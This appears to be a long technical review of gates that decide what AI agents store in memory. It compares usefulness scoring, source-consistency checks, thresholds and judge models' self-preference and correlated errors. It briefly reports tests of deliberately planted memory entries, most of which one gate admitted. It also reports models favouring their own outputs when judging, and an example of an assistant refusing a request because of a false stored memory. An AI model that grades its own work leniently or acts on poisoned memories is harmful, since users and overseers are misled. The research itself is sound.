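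The weights help explain this result, because at a weight of 0.1, moving the model's usefulness score from one extreme to the other changes the total by only 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a version of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, and a model that predicted future usefulness better might have received a larger weight. The ablation shows only that this model added little to these rules, not that language models can't judge usefulness.

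Recency probably matters so little because a gate usually scores a candidate soon after it comes up. The recency score is still 0.99 after an hour, so it is the same for nearly every candidate. Recency scores would differ more in a system that processes old conversations in bulk.

A-MAC takes 31% less time than A-mem, which calls its language model several times per candidate. Smaller differences in speed mean less. The gate with equal weights computes the same five signals as A-MAC but took 272 milliseconds longer, so variation in the model's response time can produce a gap of that size.

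### What a stricter threshold removed

Zhang and colleagues report precision, recall and the number of candidates admitted at each threshold on their validation data. The figures are consistent with a pool of 100 candidates, 36 of them good, so they can be converted to counts. The last column gives the average number of good candidates in a random draw of the same size.

| Threshold | Good admitted | Bad admitted | Bad share of store | Good in a random draw |
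|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | 36 | 64 | 64.0% | 36.0 |
| 0.50 | 35 | 58 | 62.4% | 33.5 |
| 0.55 | 34 | 49 | 59.0% | 29.9 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 46 | 60.5% | 27.4 |
| 0.65 | 21 | 36 | 63.2% | 20.5 |
| 0.70 | 16 | 26 | 61.9% | 15.1 |

At 0.55, the threshold A-MAC uses, the gate removes 15 of the 64 bad candidates and 2 of the 36 good ones. Its false-admission rate is 77%. Most of the benefit comes from raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55, which removes nine bad candidates and one good one.

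Raising the threshold above 0.55 gives a much worse trade between removing bad candidates and keeping good ones. Going to 0.60 removes three bad candidates and four good ones. Going from 0.60 to 0.65 removes 19 more, of which 9 (47%) are good, compared with 36% in the whole pool, so the stricter threshold increases the share of bad entries in the store. At 0.65 and 0.70, the gate selects candidates hardly better than chance.

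Content type may be the reason. Rules of this kind often give every candidate of one type the same score, so a small rise in the threshold could remove most candidates of that type, including good ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report scores by type, so this is a guess.

The A-MAC paper describes F1 as fairly flat between 0.50 and 0.60 and concludes that the exact threshold matters little in that range. F1 does change little, rising from 0.543 to 0.571 and then falling to 0.536. But moving from 0.55 to 0.60 loses four of the remaining 34 good entries, and a developer might care a great deal about those four. The counts are also small enough that another sample could put the best threshold at 0.50 or 0.60.

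### The cost of each kind of mistake

The best threshold depends on how much harm losing an entry would do. Du contrasts a medical agent, which must not miss a drug allergy, with a casual chat assistant, which can tolerate some forgetting. F1 doesn't reflect this difference.

The counts allow a rough comparison of the options. If each bad entry in the store carries a penalty of 1 and each good candidate lost carries a penalty of *k*, the total penalty is 49 + 2*k* at a threshold of 0.55, 64 if everything is admitted, and 36*k* if everything is rejected. The 0.55 threshold has the lowest total of the options in the table when *k* is between about 1.4 and 7.5. If losing a good entry is worse than that, as it would be with allergies, admitting everything is better. If it is less serious, an empty store would have a lower penalty than anything this gate produces.

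Leaving out an allergy can also do more harm than leaving out a preferred seat, even within the same store. A single threshold can't account for this difference, but a fixed rule that always admits allergies could.

### A retest on decisions made by users

Zhang, Ji and colleagues ran A-MAC on 1,079 new candidates. Users had said that an assistant should remember 779 of these and reject the other 300. The original conversations were not available, so the researchers had a language model write conversations around the candidates. They used the published weights and threshold, with the much newer Qwen3.8-Max as the scorer.

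The gate admitted 91% of the good candidates but rejected only 12.7% of the bad ones. By the contamination formula, about 27.0% of the resulting store would be bad, compared with 27.8% if the gate had admitted everything. Using the newer model was unlikely to help much, because its score still had a weight of 0.1.

An example in the ConMem paper suggests why the gate did so badly. A user asks for a restaurant for a colleague who doesn't eat meat, and the program extracts the candidate "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, the assistant refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. The false candidate looks like a lasting personal preference, the type of content that A-MAC's largest weight favours.

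On the same candidates, MemoryBank's rule rejected 70% of the bad ones but kept only 66% of the good ones, so 15% of the entries in the resulting store would be bad. In the original comparison, MemoryBank was less precise than A-MAC. The retest used A-MAC's published weights without relearning them for the new data, so it shows how well those settings transfer but not how well the method could perform after retraining.

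ConMem itself estimates usefulness by testing the candidate memory. A language model writes three future requests: one the memory should help with, one where it shouldn't matter, and one where it could mislead. The model answers each request with and without the memory, and two further checks compare the answers and decide whether the memory caused the difference. This method kept 89% of the good candidates and rejected 39% of the bad ones, so about 21% of the stored memories were bad. It takes at least 14 model calls per candidate and still admitted most of what users wanted to leave out.

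Usefulness scores also offer little defence against sabotage. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested deliberately planted entries, and A-MAC admitted 84% of them on average. A stricter safety checklist admitted about 15% with three models but 77% with the weakest.

### A second gate after the first

The open-source library zeph_memory can put entries that pass A-MAC through a second check, a quality gate with its own threshold of 0.55 (*quality_gate.rs*, 2026). The gate's score gives a weight of 0.4 to how much the entry differs from recent ones, 0.3 to whether its pronouns and dates are clear, and 0.3 to the absence of a contradiction with stored facts. The gate is off by default, and a developer can add a language model's score to the total.

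Without that model, no single fault can get an entry rejected. A new, clearly worded entry that contradicts a stored fact scores 0.7 and passes, and an exact duplicate with no other fault passes with 0.6. As with the INMS logic rubric, points for one quality make up for failure on another, and chaining two gates of this kind doesn't fix that. The library has one useful safeguard against excessive strictness, which is a warning when the second gate rejects more than 35% of the last 100 entries.

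### Thresholds judged by later answers

The A-MAC experiments measure whether the gate agrees with labels. *When Classic Cache Policies Fail* (2026) points out that they don't measure whether the agent then does better at its tasks. Two other systems offer evidence on task performance. Both replace the language model at the gate with a small classifier that estimates how likely each message is to be worth storing, although larger language models labelled most or all of the training examples.

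*SLICE-Mem* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine thresholds on 11,860 messages and had an agent answer questions from each resulting store. Answers scored higher for using the right memories and lower for relying on outdated ones. The score was 46.8 at a threshold of 0.1, peaked at 48.5 at 0.2, and was still 46.9 at 0.6. When the researchers repeated the question-answering at 0.2, the score was 46.6, so the differences across this range could be due to chance. At 0.9, where the gate kept only 13% of the messages, the score fell to 42.1, below the 43.6 reported with no gate.

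Strict thresholds lowered scores mainly on reasoning questions, from 46.7 at a threshold of 0.2 to 32.7 at 0.9. Scores for recommendations hardly changed. This may be because reasoning questions need several stored facts at once, so losing any one of them spoils the answer.

*MemRouter* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its classifier with random selection at a range of thresholds. It also reports F1, but its F1 measures the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer. The classifier beat random selection by 1 point when the store kept 94.5% of messages and by 11.4 points when it kept 45.9%. The gate in A-MAC did the opposite, coming closer to random selection as it got stricter. A stricter threshold can therefore improve on random selection, provided that the scores near the top still separate good candidates from bad ones.

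The classifier also beat a language model that decided what to store, by 52.0 to 45.6, and typically took 58 milliseconds per message instead of 970. Both used the same question-answering model and the same retrieval method. But in a separate comparison, storing everything scored highest, at 53.7, against 50.8 for a classifier that kept 62% of messages. The agent in that experiment could read up to 60 retrieved messages per question, which probably made clutter less harmful.

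A threshold that works with one model may also fail with another. *SAGE* (2026) tests a novelty-based gate at five fixed thresholds between 0.10 and 0.30. Answer quality stayed roughly level across all five with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but with another Qwen model it fell sharply once the threshold reached 0.15 and had collapsed by 0.30.

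## Checking facts against their source: ConsistencyGate

A gate that scores usefulness can accept a false statement that would be useful if true. In July 2026, Zhang and Li published ConsistencyGate, which they built to catch such statements. Its scorer rates how strongly a fact's source supports it.

Zhang and Li's main example is a false memory that Alice graduated in 2015, when she actually graduated in 2012. Usefulness scores can't be used to distinguish the false memory from the true one. The false date may even score higher on novelty, since the true date is less novel if the store already holds it. Zhang and Li consider their gate complementary to A-MAC, the usefulness gate of Zhang and colleagues.

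### One criterion, scored five times

A language model first extracts single-sentence facts from a text, such as a message or a document. The gate then gives the scorer one fact and the text, and the scorer returns a number between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means full and direct support, 0.5 means partial or unclear support, and 0 means no support or a contradiction. The prompt instructs the scorer not to use outside knowledge.

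The gate repeats this *K* times, normally five, and admits the fact if the average reaches the threshold:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K* ≥ 0.7

For example, scores of 1, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5 average 0.8, so the gate admits the fact. A scorer that gives the 2015 sentence partial credit for the right person and event might return 0.6 every time, and the gate would still reject it. Because support is the only criterion, a fact can't make up for a lack of support with another quality, as it could with creativity in the INMS logic rubric.

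Zhang and Li also offer an adaptive threshold for developers who can't tune one. It starts at 0.4 when the store is empty and rises to 0.8 when it is full.

### Three test sets, each half wrong

Zhang and Li planted errors in three test sets. Each correct fact has a false counterpart, so a gate that admits everything produces a store in which half the entries are false.

MemContam is a synthetic set of 1,000 correct and 1,000 false facts about five short texts, including a biography, a recipe and a spacecraft's log. The false facts change a number, insert a "not" or replace a name, sometimes with the placeholder "Another". Where none of these works, the false version adds "which is incorrect". The gate scores each fact against the short text it came from. Zhang and Li regard results on this set as an upper bound on what the gate can do.

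The other two sets use real conversations. LoCoMo-Contam takes 50 facts from ten long conversations and changes one detail in each. For example, it changes "Sweden" to "Germany" in "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago". MSC-Contam does the same with 41 facts from 20 shorter conversations, whose speakers had been given personal details to mention, such as having worked as a nurse for ten years. A language model rewrites both versions of each fact as chat messages.

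The agent reads a whole conversation and fills its store. The experimenters then add the correct facts to the store by hand, bypassing the gate. Finally, the agent extracts facts from the test messages, and the gate scores these facts against entries it retrieves from the store.

### Results with four scorers

With Qwen2.5-32B as the scorer, the gate cut contamination on the synthetic set from 50% to 1.2% and kept all the correct facts. On the conversations, it cut contamination only to 34.1% and 36.7%.

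The false-admission rates follow from these figures. On LoCoMo-Contam, recall was 0.58, so the gate admitted 29 of the 50 correct facts. For 34.1% of the admitted facts to be wrong, it must also have admitted 15 of the 50 false facts, or 30%, for a total of 44. On MSC-Contam, the gate admitted 38 of 41 correct facts and 22 of 41 false ones, or 54%. The same calculation works for the other three scorers.

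| Scorer | LoCoMo-Contam: contamination | Recall | False-admission rate | MSC-Contam: contamination | Recall | False-admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.1% | 0.58 | 30% | 36.7% | 0.93 | 54% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 18.9% | 0.60 | 14% | 26.9% | 0.93 | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.7% | 0.52 | 22% | 40.0% | 0.95 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | 0.68 | 16% | 32.1% | 0.93 | 44% |

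All four scorers lost between a third and a half of the correct facts on LoCoMo-Contam. Their results aren't quite comparable, because Gemma and Scout used the adaptive threshold and the other two used a fixed threshold of 0.7. On the synthetic set, Scout left 14.0% contamination with the adaptive threshold but only 0.3% with the fixed one.

The test sets are also small, so the 95% ranges are wide. For Qwen, they are roughly 19% to 44% for the first false-admission rate and 39% to 68% for the second.

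Some of these false admissions were harmless. Zhang and Li give the example "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", which counts as false because the message it came from had the wrong date. The extracted fact has no date, so the planted error never reached the gate. Another example, "Melanie is into pottery", agrees with a stored list of her hobbies.

The control runs suggest that this may be common. One control admitted each fact at random with a probability of 0.6, so it should have kept about 60% of the correct facts. It did so on the synthetic set but kept 90% and 83% on the conversations, probably because a message often yields several facts and counts as admitted if any of them is admitted. With two facts per message, 84% of messages would pass. If so, the measured rates overstate how many planted errors entered the store.

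### A store where a tenth of the candidates are wrong

Few agents get half their facts wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are wrong and Qwen's error rates stay the same. The contamination formula then gives the following results.

| | With the LoCoMo-Contam rates | With the MSC-Contam rates |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts admitted, out of 100 | 30 | 54 |
| Correct facts admitted, out of 900 | 522 | 837 |
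| Contamination | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Correct facts lost for each wrong one kept out | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The gate lowers contamination from 10% to about 5% or 6% in both cases, but the share of correct facts it rejects differs greatly. With the LoCoMo-Contam rates, it rejects 42% of the correct facts (378) to keep out 70 wrong ones. Gemma's rates would give contamination of 2.5% and 3.9%, with almost the same loss of correct facts.

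Another experiment makes the loss look less serious. On the original LoCoMo conversations, with no planted errors, agents with the gate answered questions about as well as agents that stored everything (F1 of 0.267 versus 0.271). Random admission lowered the score to 0.227. People repeat themselves over hundreds of turns, so the store may keep one mention of a fact even if the gate rejects another. With Scout as the scorer, the gate did more harm, lowering F1 from 0.239 to 0.202.

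### Correct facts that the gate can't confirm

Zhang and Li attribute the low recall to facts that the conversation only implies or spreads over many turns. The scorer requires explicit support and receives only the entries the program retrieves. In one of their examples, the correct fact "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" scored 0 because the relevant entry was a long sentence about why another speaker, Dave, took up engineering.

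This explanation is incomplete, because the experimenters had already put a plain statement of every correct fact in the store. If the scorer still found no support, either the search missed that statement or the fact extracted from the message differed from it. In ordinary use, the store wouldn't contain these statements, so the gate could lose even more correct facts.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested whether models check memories better when given more evidence. Three models checked memories that language models had written from long conversations, first against only the passages the writer had cited and then with up to 12 more passages from the earlier conversation. For valid memories whose citations missed support in the conversation, the extra passages raised Gemma's acceptance rate from 58.0% to 95.5%, Llama's from 85.7% to 98.2%, and Qwen's from 82.1% to 93.8%.

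But the extra passages also led Gemma to accept 77% of the unsupported memories instead of 67%, and Llama to accept 90% instead of 83%. Only Qwen accepted fewer, 81% instead of 85%. Several true statements on a related subject can make a false combination of them look supported. When Liu and Zhao replaced the plausible passages with irrelevant ones of the same length, Qwen mostly rejected the same false memories.

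Asking for more thorough checks can also make models reject valid memories. Liu and Zhao gave the models valid memories and had them confirm four other true details from the same conversation. Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed.

### Errors that nobody planted

The memories in Liu and Zhao's study also show how often agents make such mistakes unprompted. Half came from LoCoMo and half from *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for errors that memory systems make when they extract, update and use memories. Of the 391 memories with a settled label, 78 (20%) had no support in the conversation or contradicted it. That is twice the share in the example above but well below the 50% in Zhang and Li's test sets.

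These errors are subtler than a changed country. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and has a supportive circle of friends and contacts. In the stored memory, she is actively building the academy with their support. Each part has some basis in the conversation, but she only hoped to start the academy, and her circle's support was general rather than for that plan.

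Across three models and three checking methods, between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories were accepted. A store filtered this way would be between 14% and 19% wrong, compared with 20% if it admitted everything. The best result came from Gemma with the extra passages and instructions to check how the parts of a memory fit together. With the same instructions, Llama accepted 88% of the unsupported memories, so the method doesn't transfer reliably between models.

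The planted errors may therefore make ConsistencyGate look better than it would in ordinary use. But the studies used different prompts and thresholds, so the gap between their false-admission rates doesn't measure the difference in difficulty.

Liu and Zhao also measured how much harm each kind of mistake does. They gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked questions that depended on it. A distorted memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to 99 points. A lost fact was about as harmful as a false one when the agent had no other source for it. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, losing 378 correct facts to keep out 70 wrong ones does more harm than good.

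### Higher thresholds and more samples

Zhang and Li varied the threshold and the number of samples on the synthetic set. Raising the threshold made a large difference only between 0.5 and 0.7. With Qwen as the scorer, contamination was 6.9% at a threshold of 0.3, 5.5% at 0.5 and 1.2% at both 0.7 and 0.9. With Scout, it fell from 14.0% at 0.5 to 0.3% at 0.7. About 160 of the 1,000 false facts must therefore have had average scores from 0.5 up to 0.7, in the range for partial support. A sentence with one wrong detail can reasonably score in that range, so the threshold has to be high enough to treat partial support as failure.

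Results are flat between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, but Zhang and Li report no threshold sweep on conversations, where the evidence is less clear. The exact threshold may still matter there.

Using more samples reduced contamination only slightly. With Qwen and the adaptive threshold, contamination was 6.9% with one sample, 6.0% with three, 5.9% with five and 5.6% with ten. Ten samples took 683 milliseconds per fact, compared with 75 for one.

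Averaging several scores for the same fact reduces random error, because correct scores outweigh occasional mistakes. With one sample, Qwen admitted about 74 of the 1,000 false facts, and with five it still admitted about 63. If each sample had an independent 7.4% chance of passing a false fact, a majority vote of five would admit only about 4 in 1,000. ConsistencyGate averages scores instead of counting votes, so the comparison is rough, but the scorer apparently makes the same mistake about the same fact nearly every time.

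Repeated samples behave similarly in other judging tasks. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two responses and combined repeated votes from the same model. For Qwen3 models, errors in different votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

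A faster version of ConsistencyGate skips the repeated samples and asks the model for a yes or no. It calculates the score from the probabilities the model assigns to the two words, which takes 23 to 28 milliseconds per fact. On the synthetic set, it did as well as the full version or better. On LoCoMo-Contam, it did worse with every scorer. With Qwen, it left 40.0% contamination, compared with 34.1% for the full version. Zhang and Li attribute the difference to averaging several samples. However, the two versions also use different prompts and scales, and Zhang and Li don't report testing the 0-to-1 scale with a single sample on conversations.

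### Agreement with a store that was already right

The conversation tests don't really check facts against their source. The message about Caroline's move from Germany contains the error, so it supports the false fact that the agent extracts from it. A gate that compared the two would give the fact a high score. The gate in these tests can reject the fact only because the store lists Sweden as the country she moved from, and the experimenters made sure that it did.

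The name ConsistencyGate thus covers two different checks. One compares a fact with the text it came from, which can catch a model's misreading but not an error in the text itself. The other compares the fact with the store, which can catch an error in the text if the store is right. The synthetic set tests the first check, and the conversations test the second. Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for facts from documents and software tools, where the agent has a definite text to check against.

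Adding the correct facts by hand also made question-answering scores nearly useless as a measure of the gate, because the agent could find the right answer in the store whatever the gate did with the test messages. With Qwen, F1 rose only from 0.227 to 0.230 on LoCoMo-Contam and from 0.338 to 0.356 on MSC-Contam. Random admission scored 0.357 on MSC-Contam, about the same as the gate. On the synthetic set, where the experimenters added nothing by hand, F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.840.

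In none of the three test sets can a stored error produce new ones. Zhang and Li followed a synthetic run for 100 turns to show what they call a contamination cascade. Contamination fell below 3% by turn 90 with the gate. It stayed at 50% without the gate because the candidates came from a fixed list and half of them were false. Stored errors lowered the quality of the answers, but those answers never went back into the store.

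If an error reaches the store first, the same check could keep out corrections and let in repetitions of the error. This is an inference, since Zhang and Li didn't test it. Suppose one agent has stored that Caroline moved from Germany, and another later learns that she moved from Sweden. The gate would retrieve the first agent's entry, which contradicts the new fact, so the scorer would give the true fact a 0. If a third agent repeated the mistake, its fact would score 1.

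Chen and colleagues' majority gate had this effect in stores that began mostly false. In stores that began mostly true, it helped or did no harm with all five models. Chen and colleagues caution against assuming that more sophisticated gates would behave the same way. ConsistencyGate rates support and doesn't count records, so if the store contains both Sweden and Germany, the scorer might give each a middling score and reject both. Zhang and Li's test sets could settle the question if the false version of each fact were placed in the store beforehand instead of the correct one.

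## Scorers that share the errors of the writers

When ConsistencyGate scores one fact five times with the same model, the model usually repeats any mistake it makes. A scorer can likewise repeat a mistake made by the agent that wrote the candidate. A model that writes a false statement by mistake may well accept it when scoring it. In some INMS runs, gpt-4o both wrote and scored the answers, and EHRAgent approved its own work.

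In the earlier example, a fifth of the candidates were bad, and a gate that admitted 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones left a store in which 7.7% of the entries were wrong. If the scorer has the same blind spots as the writers and admits 60% of the bad candidates, the contamination formula puts the share of wrong entries at 14.3%.

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from studies of judges that rank or mark answers, with no store involved. These studies look at self-preference, where a judge rates its own text above equally good text from elsewhere, and correlated errors, where a judge gets the same questions wrong as the writer without favouring any source.

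### Self-preference and hard questions

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and then judge the summaries. In side-by-side comparisons, the models tended to prefer their own. When two models each prefer their own summary of the same article, at least one of them is wrong. When the models rated one summary at a time, as a scorer does, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of self-preference, but Llama 2 gave similar ratings to every source.

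GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After extra training, models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference.

The study didn't use human ratings to establish which summaries were better, so it couldn't separate favouritism from ordinary misjudgment. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also objects that many early studies drew judges and writers from the same pool of models, so each judge compared its own output with that of a different set of competitors.

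In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reran four earlier studies, including the one on summaries, with a control for hard questions. They took cases where a judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that. Only the difference between the two measurements counts as self-preference, because the question is equally hard both times.

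Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. The effect reversed on the news summaries, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. This result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

Some favouritism remained, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of beating a right one, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting had inconsistent effects and seemed to make Qwen models favour their own answers more.

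For a gate, the 42% matters as well as the difference. When one model both writes and scores, most of the bad candidates come from questions the model got wrong, and those are the questions it scores least accurately. The false-admission rate will be high whether the cause is favouritism or uncertainty. The remedy depends on the cause, because any unrelated scorer would remove the favouritism, but only one that can answer the questions the writer gets wrong would remove the uncertainty.

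### False passes on single criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used a measure that comes closer to a false-admission rate. Twelve models judged one another's outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. For each judge, the researchers counted how often it passed a criterion that the output had in fact failed. They then compared two rates:

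ratio = false passes on the judge's own outputs / false passes on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On 541 prompts with simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically clear. On programming problems, where the judge had to predict whether code would pass a hidden test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so the rate being multiplied by 20 is probably very low. The largest Qwen model had a ratio of 0.83, though the difference from 1 may be chance.

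A strong model's remaining mistakes may just be harder to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how often all twelve judges misjudged them and compared only outputs within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was between 1.3 and 2.8. So difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect, although some groups are small.

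If the 30% in the opening example is the rate for unrelated writers, a ratio of 1.3 raises that rate to 39% and contamination to 9.8%, while Sonnet's ratio on code raises them to 53% and 12.9%. A doubling is plausible for some models and tasks but too pessimistic for others. These ratios also describe single criteria, and a candidate that gets one false pass may still fail on its total score.

Self-preference also varies with the kind of criterion. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, it was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault and deduct points. Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for these criteria, so they used the majority verdict of five models.

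### A fixed threshold under different scorers

A judge that ranks its own answers too high may still give them low scores. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

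The comparison held each answer fixed and varied the judge, so a strong model was not counted as favouring itself just because its answers were better. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The effect was about as large without the rubric. Judges that saw the writers' names favoured themselves slightly less, so hiding names from a scorer is unlikely to help.

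A gate uses the score and ignores the rank. The table converts the published averages to a 100-point scale for comparison with the INMS threshold of 81. The threshold is only illustrative here because the rubrics differ.

| Writer | Average score from the other judges | Average score from its own model | Places gained in its own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.5 | 73.5 | 2.2 |
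| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6 | 89.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82.6 | 96.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 68.5 | 81.3 | 0.7 |

Qwen would pass its own average answer, which the other judges would fail. Terra would fail its own average answer, although the other judges would pass it and Terra ranked its own answers above 94% of competing ones. Terra seems to score strictly but still favour its own answers. In a store with several kinds of writer, a scorer like this could admit few entries, most of them from its own model.

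The table also shows roughly how much a fixed threshold depends on the scoring model. Replacing the scorer could move the scores of the same answers by 13 to 15 points.

Scores that bunch together make this worse. Averaged over all eight judges, five of the writers scored between 82 and 87, and the weakest scored 66. A threshold of 81 is just below those five averages, so shifting all scores by a few points could reverse the decision on a large share of those writers' answers. Ansari and colleagues report only averages, so individual scores could be more spread out.

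Length affects scores too. For the same question and judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a score about 12 points higher out of 100, after controlling for its writer and its position in the list. In simulated consultations of four or more turns, the increase was 23 to 25 points. Some of this could be deserved, since longer answers can be more complete and completeness is one of the criteria. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when they were answers to unrelated questions. INMS candidates get longer as they incorporate older examples, so a scorer with this bias could rate them higher with each generation.

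The evidence on fluency is less settled. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated text they could easily predict higher than humans did, but Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was linked more closely to length than to predictability.

The doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so there is no medical standard yet to check these scores against. The study shows how much the judges disagree, but not which of them is right.

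### Different models with the same wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to use a scorer from another company, but this helps less the more often different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on another, Helm.

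When two models were both wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common. On the larger leaderboard, being from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Both effects are small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%, so choosing a scorer from another company would remove only part of the agreement.

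Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. A gate that worked this way would admit a wrong answer only if the scorer had made the same mistake:

*f* = P(scorer wrong, given that the writer is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Suppose the scorer is wrong on half of the questions that the writer gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer in 60% of those shared errors, which is the Helm average, the false-admission rate is 30%. A scorer more similar to the writer might be wrong on three quarters of those questions and give the same wrong answer 80% of the time, which makes the rate 60%. These are the two cases in the opening example, with contamination rates of 7.7% and 14.3%. A model that checked its own work and always answered the same way would admit everything, so the store would be as contaminated as the candidates.

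The comparison also showed that judges overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, and underestimated more accurate models. A mediocre scorer for a shared store will therefore tend to let in weak agents' mistakes and reject correct answers that only the strongest agent could produce.

A scorer doesn't have to be from the writer's family to favour it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges saw answers in free text and marked them right or wrong without a key. The researchers measured how alike two models were from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

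similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on a little over 81% of questions by chance, so only agreement beyond that counts as similarity.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. The link remained when they controlled for each model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for larger judges.

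In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, although the smaller model got only 41% right in the multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-72B also marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers as correct, while Llama got 51% right in the multiple-choice version. If the multiple-choice scores reflect how many of the judged answers were right, Qwen2.5-72B accepted at least 51% of the smaller Qwen model's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama's.

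The closest comparison with a real filter tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on the output of Xiong and colleagues' agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. But the two filters come from the same company and differ in ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model with the writer. A clean test would compare the writers' own model with a different model that scores neutral candidates just as accurately.

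### Research proposals with no answer key

The tests described so far mostly use questions with a known answer. Agents also store plans, advice and research ideas, which are harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident.

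The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so 77% of the time. Every other model they tested scored within the range that guessing could produce, with the lowest at about 41%.

A gate has to score proposals one at a time. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's scores in that format matched the preferences in 58% of pairs at its highest reasoning effort and 46% at its lowest.

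A rough calculation shows what 58% would mean for a store if the scores of good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is halfway between their averages. A gate using the model would admit only 56% of the good proposals, along with 44% of the bad ones. If a fifth of the candidates were bad, the gate would lower the bad share only from 20% to 16.6%, while a gate with the experts' 77% would lower it to 9.7%.

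The models made some of their errors because they saw the question that had prompted each proposal. They and the researchers had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this too much weight. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Gates such as the one in INMS also show the scorer the original question, so they may overrate an entry that answers its question well but is of little use to anyone else.

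A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more resources. The experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard, because nobody carried out the proposed research to see which ideas worked.

### Panels, reference answers and human labels

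A panel of judges cancels out mistakes only if its members make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. The paper's nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding judges could never raise this above 2.6. No way of counting votes could correct the 5.1% of items that all nine judges got wrong. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item.

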